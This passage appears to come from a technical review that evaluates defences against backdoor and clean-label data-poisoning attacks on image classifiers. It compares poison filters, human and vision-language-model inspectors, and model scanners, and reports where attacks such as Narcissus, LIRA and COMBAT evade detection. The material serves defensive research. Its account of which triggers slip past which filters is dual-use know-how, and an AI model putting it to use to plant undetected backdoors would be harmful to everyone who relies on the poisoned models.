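where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between its representation and that of verified image $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image. The number $\tau$ sets how much more the closest images count. The score is the share of the total weight that falls on the two poisons, and SAGE removes the image if the share is at least one half. This assumes that the verified poisons resemble the ones still to be found. Checking 50,000 images takes four minutes, after half an hour to train the network.

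Han and colleagues tested SAGE and four other filters on CIFAR-10 with 1 percent of the training set poisoned, which is 10 percent of the target class. They used Narcissus and three attacks from *Wicked Oddities* that put hand-designed triggers on the most unusual images of the target class. After filtering, they trained a new network on the remaining images, using the same training procedure every time. The table gives attack success, then clean accuracy, in percent, averaged over ten runs.

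| Filter | Narcissus | Wicked-BadNets | Wicked-Blended | Wicked-SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 / 95 | 90 / 95 | 94 / 95 | 94 / 95 |
| Activation clustering | 4 / 90 | 89 / 95 | 94 / 94 | 94 / 94 |
| SPECTRE | 12 / 90 | 90 / 94 | 56 / 94 | 76 / 94 |
| Confusion Training | 10 / 91 | 81 / 95 | 57 / 94 | 76 / 95 |
| FLARE | 5 / 54 | 7 / 55 | 10 / 46 | 7 / 49 |
| SAGE | 13 / 93 | 27 / 95 | 46 / 95 | 34 / 94 |

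Activation clustering almost eliminated Narcissus but had almost no effect on the other three attacks. It would have seemed an excellent defence against correctly labelled poisons if tested only on Narcissus, and useless if tested only on Wicked-BadNets. How hard an attack is to detect depends on the filter, so a claim that an attack "evades detection" means little without the name of the filter.

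Narcissus was also the easiest of the four attacks for every filter in the table to detect, although it is the only one with a learned trigger. The Wicked attacks use an ordinary patch, a blended-in picture and faint stripes. Their poisoned images may be harder to find because they were unusual for their class to begin with, so they could be scattered around the edges of the class instead of forming a cluster. Han and colleagues did not test this.

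FLARE's low attack success rate means little, because the ten-class classifier it leaves is right only about half the time, which is too inaccurate to be useful. SAGE is the only filter that substantially reduced the success of all four attacks and left an accurate model. But the Wicked backdoors still work 27 to 46 percent of the time, so the paper's word "suppresses" overstates the result for those attacks.

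The comparison also favours SAGE, because only SAGE received two confirmed poisons. At a poisoning rate of 1 percent, an inspector would have to check about 200 random images to come across two poisons, and would have to recognise them. A defender who has done that already knows that the dataset is poisoned and, since the labels are correct, which class is the target. SAGE can therefore help clean up a dataset, perhaps during an incident investigation, but only after someone has discovered the poisoning.

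### False alarms and missed poisons

A filter with 95 percent recall that wrongly flags 1 percent of clean images can still remove more clean images than poisons. In a training set of 50,000 images that contains 500 poisons, it would remove 475 poisons and 495 clean images, a precision of 49 percent. Its precision is this low because clean images outnumber poisons by 99 to 1.

SAGE came very close to these numbers in another of Han and colleagues' experiments, which used targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor. Targeted poisoning makes a model misclassify one particular test image. SAGE removed an average of 995 images, of which 490 were poisons. In nine such experiments on CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisons each time, and 35 to 51 percent of the images it removed were clean.

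Other filters did worse in the same experiments. Deep k-NN removed only 205 to 406 images, but at most 219 of them were poisons, and in the worst case 19. EPIC, which drops images whose gradients are isolated from the rest, removed about 20,000 images in some runs, fewer than 60 of them poisons. Han and colleagues also ran Meta-Sift backwards, discarding the 1,000 images it ranked lowest, and found at most 105 poisons. This test is not quite fair to Meta-Sift, which is meant to get the top of the ranking right.

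The false alarms depend heavily on the reference images. When Han and colleagues picked SAGE's verified clean images at random instead of taking two from each class, the number of clean images removed rose from around 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200. (The lower figure is hard to square with their main results, where SAGE removed at least 270 clean images in every experiment on CIFAR-10.)

With fewer poisons, precision falls further. In a dataset with 25 poisons, the same imaginary filter would find about 24 of them and remove about 500 clean images, for a precision of under 5 percent. In a dataset with no poisons, it would still remove 500 clean images.

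Qi and colleagues ran several filters on an unpoisoned copy of CIFAR-10. Confusion Training flagged 2.2 percent of the images, activation clustering 3.5 percent, SPECTRE 7.5 percent and spectral signatures 15 percent. Some filters are designed to remove a fixed number of images, whether or not any are poisoned. Flagged images are therefore not evidence that the data is poisoned. Someone has to examine them to find out, and poisoned images with correct labels may not look unusual.

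False alarms matter less for the accuracy of the final model. When Qi and colleagues cut the reference set for Confusion Training from 2,000 images to 250, the filter sometimes removed more than a fifth of CIFAR-10, but the retrained models still had over 91 percent clean accuracy. A company with plenty of data might accept losing that much of it, but one with a few hundred medical scans per class probably would not.

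Missed poisons can cost more. At 95 percent recall, 25 of the 500 poisons stay in the training set, and Narcissus needed only 25 for an attack success rate of 97 percent when its developers tested it. Zhao and Lao (2023), in *UltraClean*, provide a measured example. Their filter removes noise from each image in two different ways and checks how much the network's output changes:

$$s = \|v - v_1\|_1 + \|v - v_2\|_1$$

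Here $v$ is the vector of class probabilities for the original image, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are those for the two cleaned-up copies. Zhao and Lao expect a trigger to behave like noise that grows as it passes through the network's layers, so they remove the images with the highest $s$.

One test used CIFAR-10 with 2,000 correctly labelled poisons from the Label-Consistent attack. Removing the top 10 percent of the dataset eliminated 89 percent of the poisons, but attack success was still 75 percent. Removing 20 percent eliminated 95 percent of the poisons and left attack success at 53 percent. Attack success fell to 1.6 percent only when the filter removed 30 percent of the dataset, which eliminated 97 percent of the poisons. This meant discarding 15,000 images to remove 1,948 poisons, and clean accuracy dropped from 87.7 to 85.0 percent.

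The relation between recall and attack success differs from attack to attack. On traffic signs marked with SIG's faint stripes, UltraClean found only 40 percent of 148 poisons, yet attack success fell from 52 to 2 percent. The attack was already weak and may have needed nearly all of its poisons. Recall figures from two attacks are therefore hard to compare, and a filter test should report attack success after retraining as well as the number of poisons found.

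### Poisons in the reference set

Confusion Training and many other defences need images that the defender knows to be clean. A defender whose data all comes from the same untrusted source has to choose these images from the suspect data. Zeng and colleagues studied how a defence performs when the chosen images include a poisoned one.

A frequency detector looks for unusually fine detail in an image and does not need a network trained on the suspect data. In a test with 100 clean reference images, it caught 99.95 percent of BadNets poisons. When one of the 100 reference images was poisoned, it caught 3.11 percent, presumably because it had learned to treat the trigger as a normal part of a clean image.

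Four other defences also performed worse when between 0.8 and 20 percent of the reference set was contaminated. The table gives the results with clean and contaminated reference sets.

| Defence and measure | Clean set | Contaminated set | Bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector, poisons caught | 99.95 | 3.11 | 1 in 100 |
| MNTD, accuracy score for spotting backdoored models | 99.92 | 62.78 | 10 in 1,000 |
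| Neural Cleanse, attack success after repair | 18.83 | 62.67 | 30 in 1,000 |
| I-BAU, attack success after repair | 12.58 | 81.82 | 8 in 1,000 |
| MW-Net, accuracy despite wrong labels | 91.18 | 81.84 | 20 in 100 |

Among these results, only I-BAU's match the abstract's claim that performance deteriorates dramatically with less than 1 percent of poisons in the reference set. The reference sets contained exactly 1 percent poisons for the frequency detector and MNTD, and 3 percent for Neural Cleanse. MW-Net lost nine points of accuracy only after 20 percent of its reference images had wrong labels.

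A later experiment in the same paper suggests that 3.11 percent is a bad case rather than a typical one. Zeng and colleagues drew the detector's 100 reference images at random from a dataset with 5 percent poisons, so about five of them would be poisoned. The detector then caught 45 percent of BadNets poisons, far more than in the earlier test with a single poison. For four other triggers, it caught between 0.2 and 53 percent, compared with almost 100 percent when the reference set was clean. Contamination seriously weakens the detector, but the effect varies widely and seems to depend on more than the number of poisons.

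If 1 percent of a dataset is poisoned, a random sample of 100 images has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one poison, and a sample of 1,000 almost always contains one. If only 25 of 50,000 images are poisoned, the chance for a sample of 100 is about 5 percent. SAGE uses only 20 clean images, so there are fewer to check, but Han and colleagues did not test what would happen if one of them were poisoned.

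Using a program to pick out clean images can be worse than picking at random. Zeng and colleagues tested five existing methods of ranking images, selecting 100 images per class with each. One method reconstructs a typical image of each class from the trained network and picks the images closest to it. When Narcissus poisons made up a tenth of the target class, all 100 images it picked from that class were poisons. One would expect this from a trigger that exaggerates the features of its class, because the poisons match what the network has learned about the class better than clean images do.

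Zeng and colleagues tested Meta-Sift on CIFAR-10 against 12 attacks, three of which used correctly labeled poisons. In every test, the 1,000 images it selected included no poisoned ones. The frequency detector worked almost as well with these images as its reference set as it did with a set guaranteed to be clean. Several of the same researchers had also developed Narcissus, so they knew that attack thoroughly. An independent test on attacks published after Meta-Sift would better show how far the method can be trusted.

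### Are correctly labelled poisons harder for a filter to find?

Measuring how false labels affect detection requires running the same filter on the same dataset with the same number of poisons, once with false labels and once with correct ones. Few papers do this. Qi and colleagues used the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still worked, and Zhao and Lao used different datasets and numbers of poisons for different attacks.

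In *ASSET*, Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested seven existing filters and one of their own. Some of their CIFAR-10 results allow the comparison, though that was not their aim either. Three of the seven existing filters have not yet appeared in this report. Beatrix examines how activations vary together, ABL flags images that the network learns unusually early in training, and STRIP alters each image and flags it if the network's prediction hardly changes.

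Their own filter, ASSET, trains a network on two opposing goals:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{|D_b|}\sum_{x \in D_b} L\big(f_\theta(x)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x \in D_s} L\big(f_\theta(x)\big)$$

Here $D_b$ is a reference set of 1,000 unlabeled clean images, and $D_s$ is the suspect dataset. The first term lowers the loss on clean images, and the second raises it on all images in $D_s$. The two effects roughly cancel for the clean images in $D_s$, but nothing offsets the second term for the poisons, so they end up with a high loss. When poisons are rare, clean images dominate the second term, so ASSET first selects the most suspicious images and raises the loss only on those.

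The table shows how many poisoned images each filter found when they numbered 25, or 0.05 percent of the training set. The Blended attack mixes a faint picture into the entire image.

| Filter | BadNets patch, false labels | Blended, false labels | Narcissus, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SPECTRE | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation clustering | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Beatrix | 12 | 3 | 3 |
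| ABL | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| STRIP | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Confusion Training | 24 | 23 | 0 |
| ASSET | 25 | 21 | 23 |

Every filter that found any poisons had more trouble finding Narcissus than the BadNets patch. The difference was clearest for Confusion Training, which found 24 of 25 BadNets poisons but no Narcissus poisons. It also removed nearly 2,800 clean images in the Narcissus test, so a defender would have seen it remove many images while every poison stayed in the training set.

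The middle column complicates this, because Blended poisons have false labels too, yet spectral signatures, SPECTRE, activation clustering and Beatrix found no more of them than of Narcissus poisons. For these filters, 25 poisons with a faint trigger were too few, whatever their labels. Only ABL, STRIP and Confusion Training did worse on Narcissus than on Blended. Pan and colleagues attribute Confusion Training's failure to the Narcissus trigger, which is so closely tied to the features of the target class that a network cannot forget one and keep the other. A hand-designed trigger would not have this property, even with correct labels.

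With 500 poisons, or 1 percent of the whole set, the difference mostly disappears. These figures are the percentage of poisons found.

| Filter | BadNets patch, false labels | Blended, false labels | Label-Consistent, correct labels | Sleeper Agent, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 93 | 83 | 80 | 88 |
| SPECTRE | 95 | 91 | unclear | 99 |
| Activation clustering | 17 | 90 | 91 | 76 |
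| Beatrix | 97 | 89 | 91 | 70 |
| ABL | 94 | 92 | 87 | 73 |
| STRIP | 11 | 17 | 100 | 63 |
| Confusion Training | 100 | 97 | 100 | 95 |
| ASSET | 97 | 100 | 96 | 97 |

(For SPECTRE on the Label-Consistent attack, the paper reports that the filter found 99.8 percent of the poisons and that attack success afterwards was still 100 percent. A single remaining poison could hardly do that, so one of the two figures must be wrong.)

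Correct labels and missing triggers do not always hide poisons from filters. Spectral signatures, Beatrix and ABL found fewer correctly labelled poisons than BadNets ones, but activation clustering and STRIP found far more, and Confusion Training and ASSET found nearly all of both kinds. Neither Sleeper Agent's poisons nor Saha and colleagues' hidden-trigger poisons contain the trigger. Every filter found most of the Sleeper Agent poisons, but spectral signatures usually found none of the hidden-trigger ones.

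Qi and colleagues' results are just as uneven, although their poisoning rates differ. Activation clustering found all the BadNets poisons, none of the Label-Consistent ones and 99.5 percent of the SIG ones. The frequency detector found every Label-Consistent poison but only 41 percent of the SIG ones. Confusion Training found all the poisons in all three attacks.

In Zhao and Lao's experiments, spectral signatures found 81 percent of the poisons in the strongest version of the Label-Consistent attack, and STRIP also did well against it. These results contradict their statement that the two filters work only on false labels, though both filters failed against the hidden-trigger attack.

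A comparison across two papers gives the claim better support. Pan and colleagues put a patch on 500 CIFAR-10 images with false labels, and SPECTRE found 95 percent of them while Confusion Training found all of them. Han and colleagues put a patch on 500 CIFAR-10 images with correct labels, choosing unusual images, and ran the same two filters. The attack still succeeded 90 percent of the time after SPECTRE and 81 percent of the time after Confusion Training. A correctly labelled patch needs many images to work, so both filters must have left a large share of the poisons in place. However, each group used its own implementations, and results can vary widely between implementations of the same filter. In tests with BadNets, activation clustering flagged 40 percent of clean images in Pan and colleagues' experiments and 2.5 percent in Qi and colleagues'.

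All of these comparisons change the trigger, the choice of images, or both, along with the labels. Changing only the labels would be easy but not very informative, because the same patch on random ships with correct labels barely produces a backdoor. A filter that missed those poisons would have missed something harmless. An attacker who wants correct labels has to make up for the lost strength with a different trigger, different images or more poisons, each of which has its own effect on the filters.

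The evidence therefore shows that some attacks with correct labels get past some filters that catch a patch with false labels, but not that correct labels are harder to detect in general. Narcissus got past such filters with 25 poisons, and Wicked-BadNets with 500. This is a serious problem for a defender who relies on one filter, because nobody knows in advance which attack a dataset contains. ASSET did well on everything in these tests, but its designers ran them. Against Narcissus, it cut attack success from 99.7 to 9.7 percent by removing 23 of the 25 poisons, along with about 170 clean images.

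In most of these tests the defender trained a network from scratch. Many developers instead fine-tune a pretrained network, and Pan and colleagues found that this makes poisons harder to filter out. When a fifth of the images carried a BadNets patch, activation clustering found 89 percent of the poisons with training from scratch and 22 percent with fine-tuning. Beatrix found 99 and 64 percent. Sleeper Agent's poisons also became harder for all eight filters to find, even though they made up a larger share of the fine-tuning data. Their plots of the representations suggest that fine-tuning has this effect because a pretrained network already has good features for ordinary images, and after fine-tuning, the poisons overlap more with the clean images of their class.

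## Tests of human inspectors

When a filter flags an image, someone usually has to look at it and decide whether it is poisoned. Researchers have tested people on two versions of this task. In one, people check training images and their labels before anyone trains a model on them, as in a data audit. In the other, they try to tell triggered images from ordinary ones, as someone monitoring a trained model's inputs might. The second task differs because those inputs have no labels.

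### Annotators checking training images

Zeng and colleagues tested the first job while developing Meta-Sift, their filter for picking out clean images. They recruited 48 annotators from three data-labelling companies and made 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Each set contained 100 images poisoned by a different attack. Three annotators inspected each set, and none saw more than one set. A web page showed them an image with its label, and they judged whether the image was clean and matched the label.

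One of the 16 attacks changed only the labels. Ten changed both the image and the label. Their triggers included BadNets patches, WaNet's slight warp and the generated triggers of *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*. The other five changed only the image. These were the Label-Consistent attack, the hidden-trigger attack and three versions of Narcissus.

| What the attacker changed | Attacks | Annotators | Poisons missed | Poisons among the images passed as clean |
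|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 3 | 8.3 percent | about 1.0 percent |
| Image and label | 10 | 30 | 10.8 percent | about 1.3 percent |
| Image only | 5 | 15 | over 86 percent | about 9.5 percent |

Annotators also wrongly flagged 9.13 percent of the clean images. The estimates in the last column assume the same rate of false alarms in all three groups.

When the labels were correct, inspection reduced the share of poisoned images only from 10 percent to about 9.5 percent. Zeng and colleagues describe this as close to random guessing, which would miss about 90 percent of the poisoned images. The annotators did slightly better than that, flagging up to 14 percent of the poisoned images and only 9 percent of the clean ones.

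The likely reason is that a wrong label is easy to see and a faint pattern is not. The results suggest that annotators relied almost entirely on the labels. They caught 91.7 percent of the images that only had a wrong label and 89.2 percent of those that had a trigger as well. If they had also been noticing triggers, the second group should have been easier. (The first figure comes from only three people, so the small difference between the two means little.)

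If the labels are false, a faint or learned trigger therefore seems to give an attacker little protection from a data audit. The 10.8 percent is an average over ten attacks, but it is unlikely that most annotators missed any one of them unless they caught nearly everything in the other nine.

Abbasi and colleagues say that correctly labelled poisons are far harder to detect than relabelled ones. Tests of filters gave mixed support for this, but the evidence from human inspectors is much clearer.

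Even when the poisoned images had false labels, annotators missed so many that the images they passed as clean would make a poor reference set for a defense. The defense I-BAU, for example, failed when an even smaller share of its reference set was poisoned.

Zeng and colleagues also compared people with the five ranking programs they had tested. They report that people did much better than the programs when labels had been changed, but worse than most of them when only the images had been changed. The second claim is hard to reconcile with their own figures. Only one of the five programs beat random selection on Narcissus, and only two did on another attack with correct labels. The programs also had an easier task, because they only had to pick out some clean images, while people had to judge every image.

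### How far the annotator study reaches

Han and colleagues write in their summary that 48 professional annotators inspected 16 attacks and missed over 86 percent of the poisons whose labels were intact. This is accurate but easy to misread, because the 86 percent comes from the 15 annotators who inspected the five attacks that left labels intact. Three of those five were versions of Narcissus.

The annotators were professional image labellers, but looking for tampering is a different task. Zeng and colleagues do not mention teaching them what triggers look like, and a question about whether the image matched its label may have drawn their attention to the labels. They may also have worked fast. Zeng and colleagues' instructions for repeating the test allow 30 minutes for 1,000 images, less than two seconds per image.

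Han and colleagues argue that quick visual screening is not enough for correctly labelled data, and that someone must examine each image slowly. Slow examination may help with some triggers, but the annotator study did not test it, and extra time does not help if the change is too faint to see.

Their filter, SAGE, needs two confirmed poisons to start from. If 1 percent of a dataset is poisoned and an inspector performs like these annotators, the inspector would have to look at about 1,400 images to flag two poisons, and would also wrongly flag about 130 clean images. Some further test would then have to find the two poisons among the flagged images.

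### Recognising a triggered traffic sign

As part of their work on WaNet, Nguyen and Tran tested whether people could spot images containing a trigger. They took 25 images of German traffic signs, made a triggered copy of each, and mixed the copies with the originals. Forty people learned how the attack worked and then judged whether each of the 50 images was genuine, which gave 2,000 answers per attack.

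Doan and colleagues ran the same kind of test on LIRA, whose trigger is very faint learned noise. They apparently reused Nguyen and Tran's figures for the older attacks, since the numbers match to the decimal. If so, one group of people probably judged LIRA and a different group judged the attacks it was compared with.

The table shows how often people called each kind of image genuine, followed by the overall error rate, all in percent. Both papers instead report the share of wrong answers. ReFool uses a faint reflection as its trigger.

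| Attack | Triggered images called genuine | Clean images called genuine | Wrong answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7 | 93.9 | 7.4 |
| Blended | 1.4 | 89.9 | 5.7 |
| SIG | 2.7 | 97.4 | 2.6 |
| ReFool | 2.3 | 86.9 | 7.7 |
| WaNet | 38.6 | 82.6 | 28.0 |
| LIRA | 60.8 | 60.0 | 50.4 |

For LIRA, people called 60.8 percent of triggered images genuine and 60.0 percent of clean ones (first two columns), so their answers barely depended on whether the image carried a trigger. An overall error rate of 50 percent would not show this by itself, because someone who called every image genuine would also be wrong half the time. With 1,000 answers for each kind of image, a gap of about four points could easily arise by chance. The test therefore rules out a useful ability to see the noise, though not a very slight one.

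The inspectors leaned towards answering "genuine", and did so equally for altered and untouched images, so the 60.8 percent is not evidence that LIRA fooled them more often than guessing would. They also called 40 percent of the untouched signs fakes, compared with 6.1 percent in the test with patches. People who know that some images are altered but cannot see which ones will mistake many untouched images for fakes.

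WaNet's result is weaker than Nguyen and Tran suggest. They conclude that humans cannot detect the warped images, and describe the 38.6 percent as not far from the 50 percent of random selection, but people recognised most of the clean signs as genuine and answered correctly 72 percent of the time overall. Nguyen and Tran also note that flaws such as a circular sign that was not quite round or a sign with a slightly curved edge gave some of the warped images away.

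The test was easier than real inspection in two ways. Every triggered sign was in the same set as its original, so participants could notice two nearly identical pictures and compare them. Half the images had triggers, a far larger share than an inspector would normally see. LIRA's result is more convincing because people failed even under these conditions. WaNet's warps might be harder to spot without the originals.

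LIRA's test has little bearing on data audits, because nobody outside the attacker's team needs to see a triggered image until someone uses the backdoor. Even then, many systems have no one watching their inputs. The result matters more to an investigator who reviews stored inputs after an incident. The test does not show that people would miss LIRA's images if they appeared with false labels in a training set.

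### Larger images

The annotators in the Meta-Sift study looked at CIFAR-10 images, which are so small that some clean ones are hard to recognise. This may explain some of the false alarms and missed labels. Zeng and colleagues note that they used only one dataset and suggest testing whether resolution matters. Nguyen and Tran's classifier also used traffic signs resized to 32 by 32 pixels, but it is unclear whether people saw them at that size.

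In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could spot poisoned training images with correct labels and a learned trigger. They briefed 20 participants on typical triggers and asked them to pick the one poisoned image in each group of five. Random guessing would be wrong 80 percent of the time. The participants were wrong 80.78 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 and, on larger images, 80.43 percent for ten classes of ImageNet and 79.45 percent for photographs of cars.

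Everyone has to choose one image from each group, so a general tendency to answer "genuine" cannot affect the result. This makes the result easier to interpret than the traffic-sign figures. Higher resolution evidently did not help people find this trigger. However, the poisoned images came from an image generator, whose output has small flaws that can hide a trigger, so people might do better with altered photographs. The researchers were also testing their own attack, as were Nguyen and Tran, and Doan and colleagues.

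People can be much better at spotting triggers in text. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025), students easily picked out some unnatural sentences but did worse than chance when the trigger was a topic.

### Help from software and AI models

The participants in these image tests apparently relied on their eyes alone. Doan and colleagues made LIRA's noise visible by subtracting the original image from the triggered one and amplifying the difference. An inspector who has only the triggered image cannot do that, and raising its contrast would amplify the sign along with the noise. Software that removes the smooth parts of a picture and keeps the fine detail might help more, since the frequency detector finds some poisons in a similar way.

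A program can also choose which images a person looks at. Turner, Tsipras and Madry showed that this works well for false labels. It could do harm when the labels are correct. The filter in the earlier example flags 475 poisons and 495 clean images, and a person as accurate as the Meta-Sift annotators might review all 970.

If the poisons have false labels, the reviewer would confirm about 424 of them and return about 450 clean images to the training set. If the poisons are correctly labelled, the reviewer would confirm at most 67 and return more than 400 of them to the training set. A defender who suspects correctly labelled poisons would do better to delete everything the filter flags, if they have enough data to spare.

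In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) used five vision-language models as the inspectors. These are AI models that take a picture and a written request and reply in words. The five were Grok-3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and two from OpenAI. The request listed things to look for, including stickers, unnatural make-up, accessories that looked digitally inserted, and pixel-level noise. The system flagged an image as poisoned if at least three of the five found something suspicious.

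Wahida and colleagues tested the system on 100 images from each of two collections of faces and from CIFAR-10, with 10 to 17 percent of them poisoned. They report that it detected the poisoned images with 100 percent accuracy, but that figure is uncertain because each dataset had so few poisoned images. A system that misses a quarter of all poisoned images would still have about a 6 percent chance of finding ten out of ten.

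The triggers were also fairly easy to spot. Some were make-up, which changes a visible part of the face. Wahida and colleagues say the others came from the hidden-trigger attack. Poisoned images from that attack should not show the trigger patch, but the CIFAR-10 experiment, as described, put patches on the training images themselves. The test therefore gives little reason to expect these models to detect noise as faint as LIRA's. Newer models may do better, but they would need to be tested on faint learned triggers.

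The models received the images without their labels, so the experiment did not measure how well they detect false labels. The researchers also had to read each reply themselves and decide whether it meant "clean" or "poisoned". Five models produced 1,500 replies for 300 images, and would produce 250,000 for the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set.

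## Tests that examine the finished model

Someone who downloads a model with a LIRA backdoor has no poisoned images to filter or inspect, and had no control over how the supplier trained the model. Zhu and colleagues exclude such attacks from their training-time defence because the attacker controls the training. The customer can still search the model for a trigger, check for suspicious inputs, or retrain the model to try to remove any backdoor.

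### What the older tests assume

Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, assumes that a backdoor makes one class unusually easy to reach. In an ordinary model, it takes a large change to make pictures of other things count as ships. In a model with a yellow-square backdoor, the square is enough. For each class $t$, the program searches for a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$, which marks where the pattern covers the image, that together move clean images into that class:

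$$\min_{m,\,p} \sum_i L\big(f_\theta((1-m)\odot x_i + m\odot p),\, t\big) + \lambda \|m\|_1$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and the last term keeps the mask small. The program then computes an anomaly index, which is high if one class needs a much smaller pattern than the rest. As Huynh and colleagues explain, an index above 2 marks the model as backdoored.

STRIP tests inputs while a model is in use. It overlays other pictures on each incoming image and records the model's answers. When a photograph of a frog is mixed with a truck, a cat and a horse, the answers usually vary. If the frog carries a patch that survives the mixing, the model keeps answering "ship". STRIP measures this by the entropy of the class probabilities $p_k$:

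$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Low entropy is suspicious because it means the model's predictions stay confident despite the mixing. The defender needs only some clean pictures and the model's outputs, but STRIP cannot reveal a backdoor until someone tries to use it.

Fine-pruning assumes that the backdoor depends on neurons that ordinary images barely activate. The defender runs clean images through the model, removes the least active neurons and then briefly trains the rest on clean data. This may remove a backdoor, but it does not show whether there was one.

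Heat maps mark the parts of an image that contributed most to the model's answer. *SoK*, a systematic evaluation of triggers (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023), tested them on backdoored models whose trigger was a black patch. In three of four network designs, adding the patch to an image moved the highlighted area to the patch, while a clean model's map stayed the same. On images without the patch, the backdoored and clean models had similar maps. The method therefore helps mainly when the defender already has a triggered image.

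The simplest repair is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of clean, correctly labelled images. The defender assumes that this training will weaken the model's response to the trigger, and does not look for the trigger itself.

### Triggers that differ from image to image

Neural Cleanse looks for one pattern that works on every image. LIRA's generator can compute different noise for each image, so there may be no such pattern. If the generator produces nearly the same noise every time, Neural Cleanse has a better chance of detecting the backdoor.

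STRIP can also miss learned triggers. It mixes the input with another picture, which weakens a faint noise trigger and puts it on an image it was not computed for. The model may then stop responding to the trigger, so its answers vary as they would for a clean input. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* makes this more likely by training the model to ignore a trigger taken from another image.

Doan and colleagues report that LIRA gets past existing defences. Huynh and colleagues report the same for COMBAT, whose generator also computes a separate trigger for each image. These are their Neural Cleanse results:

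| Dataset | Index of clean model | Index of COMBAT model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.18 | 1.63 |
| Ten classes of ImageNet | 1.12 | 1.56 |
| CelebA | 1.25 | 1.49 |

All three backdoored models pass, since their indices are below 2. But each scores higher than the clean model for the same dataset, so the backdoor may leave a trace that the standard threshold misses. A threshold of 1.4 would have separated the backdoored models from the clean ones, but six models are too few to choose a threshold from, and a customer with one downloaded model has no clean copy to compare it with.

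In the STRIP test, the range of entropy for COMBAT's triggered images was about the same as for a clean model. Huynh and colleagues also pruned neurons but found no point at which clean accuracy was high and attack success was low. The heat maps showed a BadNets patch clearly, but for COMBAT the highlighted areas were spread out and varied in size and position.

Huynh and colleagues conclude that COMBAT bypasses "all state-of-the-art backdoor defenses". That claim is too strong, because the paper was published in 2024 and its main comparison uses five defences from 2018 to 2021. Several of these are also much better suited to a small, fixed patch than to COMBAT's trigger. An appendix reports further experiments, but tests by people who did not design the attack are more informative.

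### Neural Cleanse in independent tests

Abad and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 models with three kinds of trigger: the BadNets patch, WaNet's warp, and SSBA. In SSBA, a neural network hides a short text in each image, so the trigger differs from image to image, but the attacker does not train it together with the victim's model.

| Trigger | ResNet | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
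| BadNets patch | found, right class | found, right class | found, wrong class | missed |
| WaNet | found, class unclear | missed | missed | found, class unclear |
| SSBA | found, several classes | found, several classes | missed | found, several classes |

Neural Cleanse missed a plain patch in one network and detected SSBA in three, so the result evidently depends on the network's design as well as the type of trigger. It may also have missed some backdoors because they were weak, since WaNet's attack success rate was at most 59 percent in these experiments. Abad and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate, and they did not test jointly learned triggers.

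In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger test that does include such triggers. They built most of their models with BackdoorBench, a public collection of code for backdoor experiments. The offline attacks included LIRA, Input-Aware, WaNet and BadNets. They report that, on a sample of 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models, Neural Cleanse detected 45 percent of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 14 percent of the clean ones.

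The 45 percent figure seems to be an error, because the paper's detection rates for the four datasets together come to 58 percent. Both figures are poor, especially since Yu and colleagues had adjusted the threshold for each combination of network and dataset. A better threshold therefore doesn't make the method reliable in general, though it might have helped with the six models in the COMBAT experiment.

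Yu and colleagues say that Neural Cleanse did well on BadNets but failed on more complex triggers, as expected from its assumption. They do not report results for LIRA separately. Their results support the attack researchers' claim that Neural Cleanse is unreliable, but do not show how much of this unreliability is due to the trigger being learned.

Neural Cleanse is also slow, because it runs a separate search for every class. Yu and colleagues measured about six minutes per model on CIFAR-10 and over 24 hours on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

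### Signs in the last layer

The scanner that Yu and colleagues propose, DFBScanner, does not look for a trigger. It examines only the weights of the model's last layer, which turns the representation $f(x)$ into a score for each class $k$:

$$z_k = w_k^\top f(x) + b_k$$

Here $w_k$ holds the weights for class $k$ and $b_k$ is a constant added to its score. For a backdoor to work, the network must score the target class highest when it sees triggered images from any other class. Training often achieves this by changing the target class's $w_k$ or $b_k$ in an unusual way, whatever the trigger looks like. The average weight rises in some networks, the constant rises in others, and in others only the shape of the weight distribution changes.

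DFBScanner combines up to 62 statistics of the last layer, such as the average and overall size of each class's weights. It compares the scores with the average for clean models of the same kind and flags a model that differs too much. The test requires no images and takes about a thousandth of a second on an ordinary processor.

On the same 1,410 models, DFBScanner detected 97.2 percent of the backdoored ones and wrongly flagged 1.0 percent of the clean ones. Of six other scanners, five detected between 22 and 64 percent. The sixth, BARBIE, detected 88 percent but also flagged 59 percent of the clean models.

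On the full set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, DFBScanner again detected 97.2 percent of the backdoored models, but its false alarm rate rose to 4.2 percent. On CIFAR-10, it detected 90 percent, with a false alarm rate of 7 percent. For one small network design on that dataset, it detected only 66 percent.

Yu and colleagues tuned the scanner on separate models that carried the same types of attack, which could have given it an advantage. But when they tuned it on a random half of the attacks, it still detected at least 88 percent on every dataset. They also tested it without reference models, on collections that mixed a few backdoored models with many clean ones. It found nearly all of the backdoored models by looking for those that differed from the rest.

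These results weaken the claim that learned triggers leave no detectable trace in a finished model. However, the scanner is reliable only when attackers have not prepared for it. When Yu and colleagues trained models to evade it, detection fell to between 2.5 and 65 percent, while clean accuracy dropped by only one to three points. Both outcomes are consistent with the undetectability theorems, because a test can catch today's common attacks without catching every possible one.

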